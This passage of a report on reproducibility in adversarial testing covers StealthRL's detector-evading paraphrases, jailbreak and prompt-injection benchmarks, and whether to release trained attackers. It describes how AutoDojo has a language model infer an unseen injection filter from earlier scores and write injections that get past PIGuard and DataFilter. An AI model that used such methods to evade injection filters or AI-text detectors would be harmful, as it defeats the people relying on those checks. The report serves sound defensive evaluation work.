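The outcomes of individual attempts are more useful than any average because other people can recombine them, for example to count how many of StealthRL's paraphrases get past all four detectors.

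A list of failed runs keeps testers from quietly dropping attackers that learned nothing, and the range of settings searched shows how hard they tried. Andam and colleagues report that earlier studies of learned attackers often left out the settings they had searched, and they publish their own ranges in full. They also say they left out another defence, ACoE, because it had not converged after two million training steps, so readers know it failed in training and not under attack.

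The tester should keep the code as well as a description of it. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for Radial, another of the robot defences, trained robots with a different objective from the one in its paper. Some of the older code also depends on versions of the robot simulator that nobody maintains.

The advrl software library saves five files for each attack: the robot's configuration, the attack's configuration, the random seeds, the reward in every episode and a set of summary statistics. These are enough to recalculate the summary or retrain the attacker. But they don't include the attacker's parameters or the altered sensor readings, so another team with only these files could not resample or rescore the attack. Retraining is affordable for small simulated robots, but with a large language model it might be too expensive for anyone else to try.

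### When a hosted model changes

Many tests depend on models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it, and after that nobody can repeat the test exactly.

StealthRL's main results are fairly easy to repeat because all four detectors can be downloaded. The quality ratings are harder to repeat because they came from gpt-5-nano, which OpenAI hosts. Ranganath and Ramesh published the exact instructions they gave it, but a different model could produce different ratings from the same instructions. They also trained StealthRL through a hosted service, so a team without access to it would have to rebuild the training software from the published settings.

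*AutoDojo*, a prompt injection benchmark published in June 2026 by Ma, Li and colleagues, is more exposed to the withdrawal of hosted models. They attacked AI agents that ran on hosted models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the attacks. They criticise the attacks by Nasr and colleagues as not reproducible because people often helped to produce them. Automating the attack removes that problem, but repeating their own test exactly still depends on several companies keeping old models available.

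Saved outputs let other researchers repeat part of a test. If the judge is no longer available, people or a new model can judge the saved responses again, and scoring a sample by hand shows how the old and new judges differ. Researchers can also recount the results under a stricter definition of success or check that the attacks stayed within the rules. But if the defence is no longer available, no one can make a fresh attempt on it or train a new attacker against it, and replaying the saved attacks on its successor tests a different defence.

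A tester can check whether a hosted model changed during her test by running the same small set of saved attacks several times at the beginning and again at the end, then comparing the success rates. If the rates clearly differ, she should not pool the results from before and after the change.

### Shared benchmarks and libraries

Shared infrastructure saves testers from rebuilding everything and removes many accidental differences between studies. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for image classifiers that fixes the images, the permitted change and the attack. The attack is AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described earlier. The organisers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. By 2021, they had published more than 120 evaluations and offered more than 80 of the models for download.

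RobustBench also excludes classifiers that give the attacker no gradient, have random components or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such defences often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. The organisers accept that these exclusions bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules when a reliable standard test exists for these designs.

HarmBench (2024) and JailbreakBench (2024) applied the same approach to jailbreaks. Each provides a fixed list of harmful requests and a standard judge, and JailbreakBench also collects the jailbreak texts so that others can rescore them. AgentDojo (2024) provides standard simulated workplaces for AI agents. It uses programs to check what the agent did, and its default attack is a handwritten prompt injection.

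For learned attackers, the advrl library has three training methods and six defences, each in a single file. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) describes a second library for reinforcement learning, which standardises how the trained agent, attack, defence and measure of success fit together. The library calculates each episode's seed with a fixed formula and saves the results in a structured form. Its three attacks are all gradient-based, so it doesn't yet include a learned attacker.

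Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with three seeds for each. As with StealthRL, the seeds varied only the test, since the study used just six trained agents, one for each pairing of three training methods with two simulated environments. One agent, which drove a simulated car on a motorway, scored exactly 1.000 (no change from normal) under all three attacks, with every defence shown. One of the same defences cut another driving agent's score by more than 80%. The first agent might be very robust, or it might choose the same action whatever it sees, and readers could tell which from a log of its actions.

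### When the standard attack becomes a target

A standard attack makes scores comparable, but defenders also know exactly which attack they have to stop. Croce and colleagues foresaw that new defences might overadapt to AutoAttack, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and list both AutoAttack's result and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the top three classifiers in their paper, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that AutoAttack was hard to improve on against defences of the permitted kind.

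AutoAttack can fail badly on some kinds of defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a group of classifiers, combined at random, that kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers estimate that adaptive attacks would reduce it to almost zero. RobustBench's rule against random components would exclude this defence, but a designer who ran AutoAttack independently and reported the score could mislead readers.

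Defenders can also learn to recognise the standard attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors caught almost all of AutoAttack's altered images, and concluded that the attack changes images too obviously to be realistic. A defender could therefore score well by blocking AutoAttack's images while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who takes the detector into account, as Carlini and Wagner's attackers did in 2017.

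The same thing happened with AgentDojo's stock attack. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. AutoDojo kept AgentDojo's tasks and scoring but used new injections, which raised the rate to 28.0%. In each of six rounds, a language model used the scores of earlier injections to infer what kind of defence was in place, without being told, and wrote another injection. Against DataFilter, another filter, the new injections raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

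AutoDojo standardises the procedure for producing attacks instead of the attacks themselves, which makes it harder for a defender to prepare for particular wording. AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the stock attack, partly because Ma and colleagues require each injection to differ from all the injections the procedure started with. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher rate. Testers should also run the full procedure on any new defence, because the injections Ma and colleagues published are now another static set.

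Croce and colleagues note that researchers had tested new attacks on the same two public defences so often that some of the attacks may be overfitted to those defences.

### Publishing or withholding the attacker

The material that lets others repeat a test can also help people who want to cheat. Ranganath and Ramesh released StealthRL's code and trained model in 2026, arguing that openness will speed up work on defences. Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo's program with a library of injections optimised for particular models and defences. The code for advrl and RoAd-RL is also public, but software that disturbs a simulated robot's sensors poses much less risk. These cases don't show what testers usually decide, since people are less likely to notice when an attacker is withheld.

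The strongest reason to publish an attacker is that outsiders can then check the results. The designers of DEPO, a rival paraphraser, did this by running StealthRL. Defenders can also use a published attacker to produce training examples. Withholding an attacker may achieve little if other attacks are easy to obtain, such as a short program that replaces letters with look-alikes.

A published model cannot be withdrawn, however. Attackers can use a released attack model immediately without training their own, while a university may wait months for an improved detector. AutoDojo's injections were written for simulated tasks, but its program could help someone adapt them to a real agent.

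StealthRL seems a fairly easy case for release, because it damages the text and cheaper attacks exist. The choice would be harder for an attacker that kept every fact intact and beat the detectors universities actually buy. Testers could then consider several arrangements between full release and secrecy:

- **Vetted access.** Approved researchers query the attacker on the tester's servers, so its parameters stay private. They can resample it but not inspect it fully. Someone other than the tester should approve applicants, or she could turn away her critics.
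- **Delayed release.** The tester gives the detectors' owners a fixed period to respond before she publishes. This helps only if they can improve their detectors in that time, and it does nothing for a detector that nobody maintains.
- **Partial release.** She publishes the training code and a sample of attacks but keeps the trained model. Skilled teams can still retrain it, including skilled attackers, but a student can't simply download it.
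- **A third-party test.** A laboratory holds the attacker, runs it on any detector that a defender submits and reports the success rate.

Defenders also can't train on a private attacker's output beforehand, which makes it a better test than a public one in that respect. They could still learn from repeated submissions, so the laboratory would need to limit these and retrain the attacker against each new detector. But outsiders couldn't discover a mistake like the one that made the image changes ten times too large. To reduce that risk, the laboratory could let an independent reviewer rescore a random sample of the attacks after every test.
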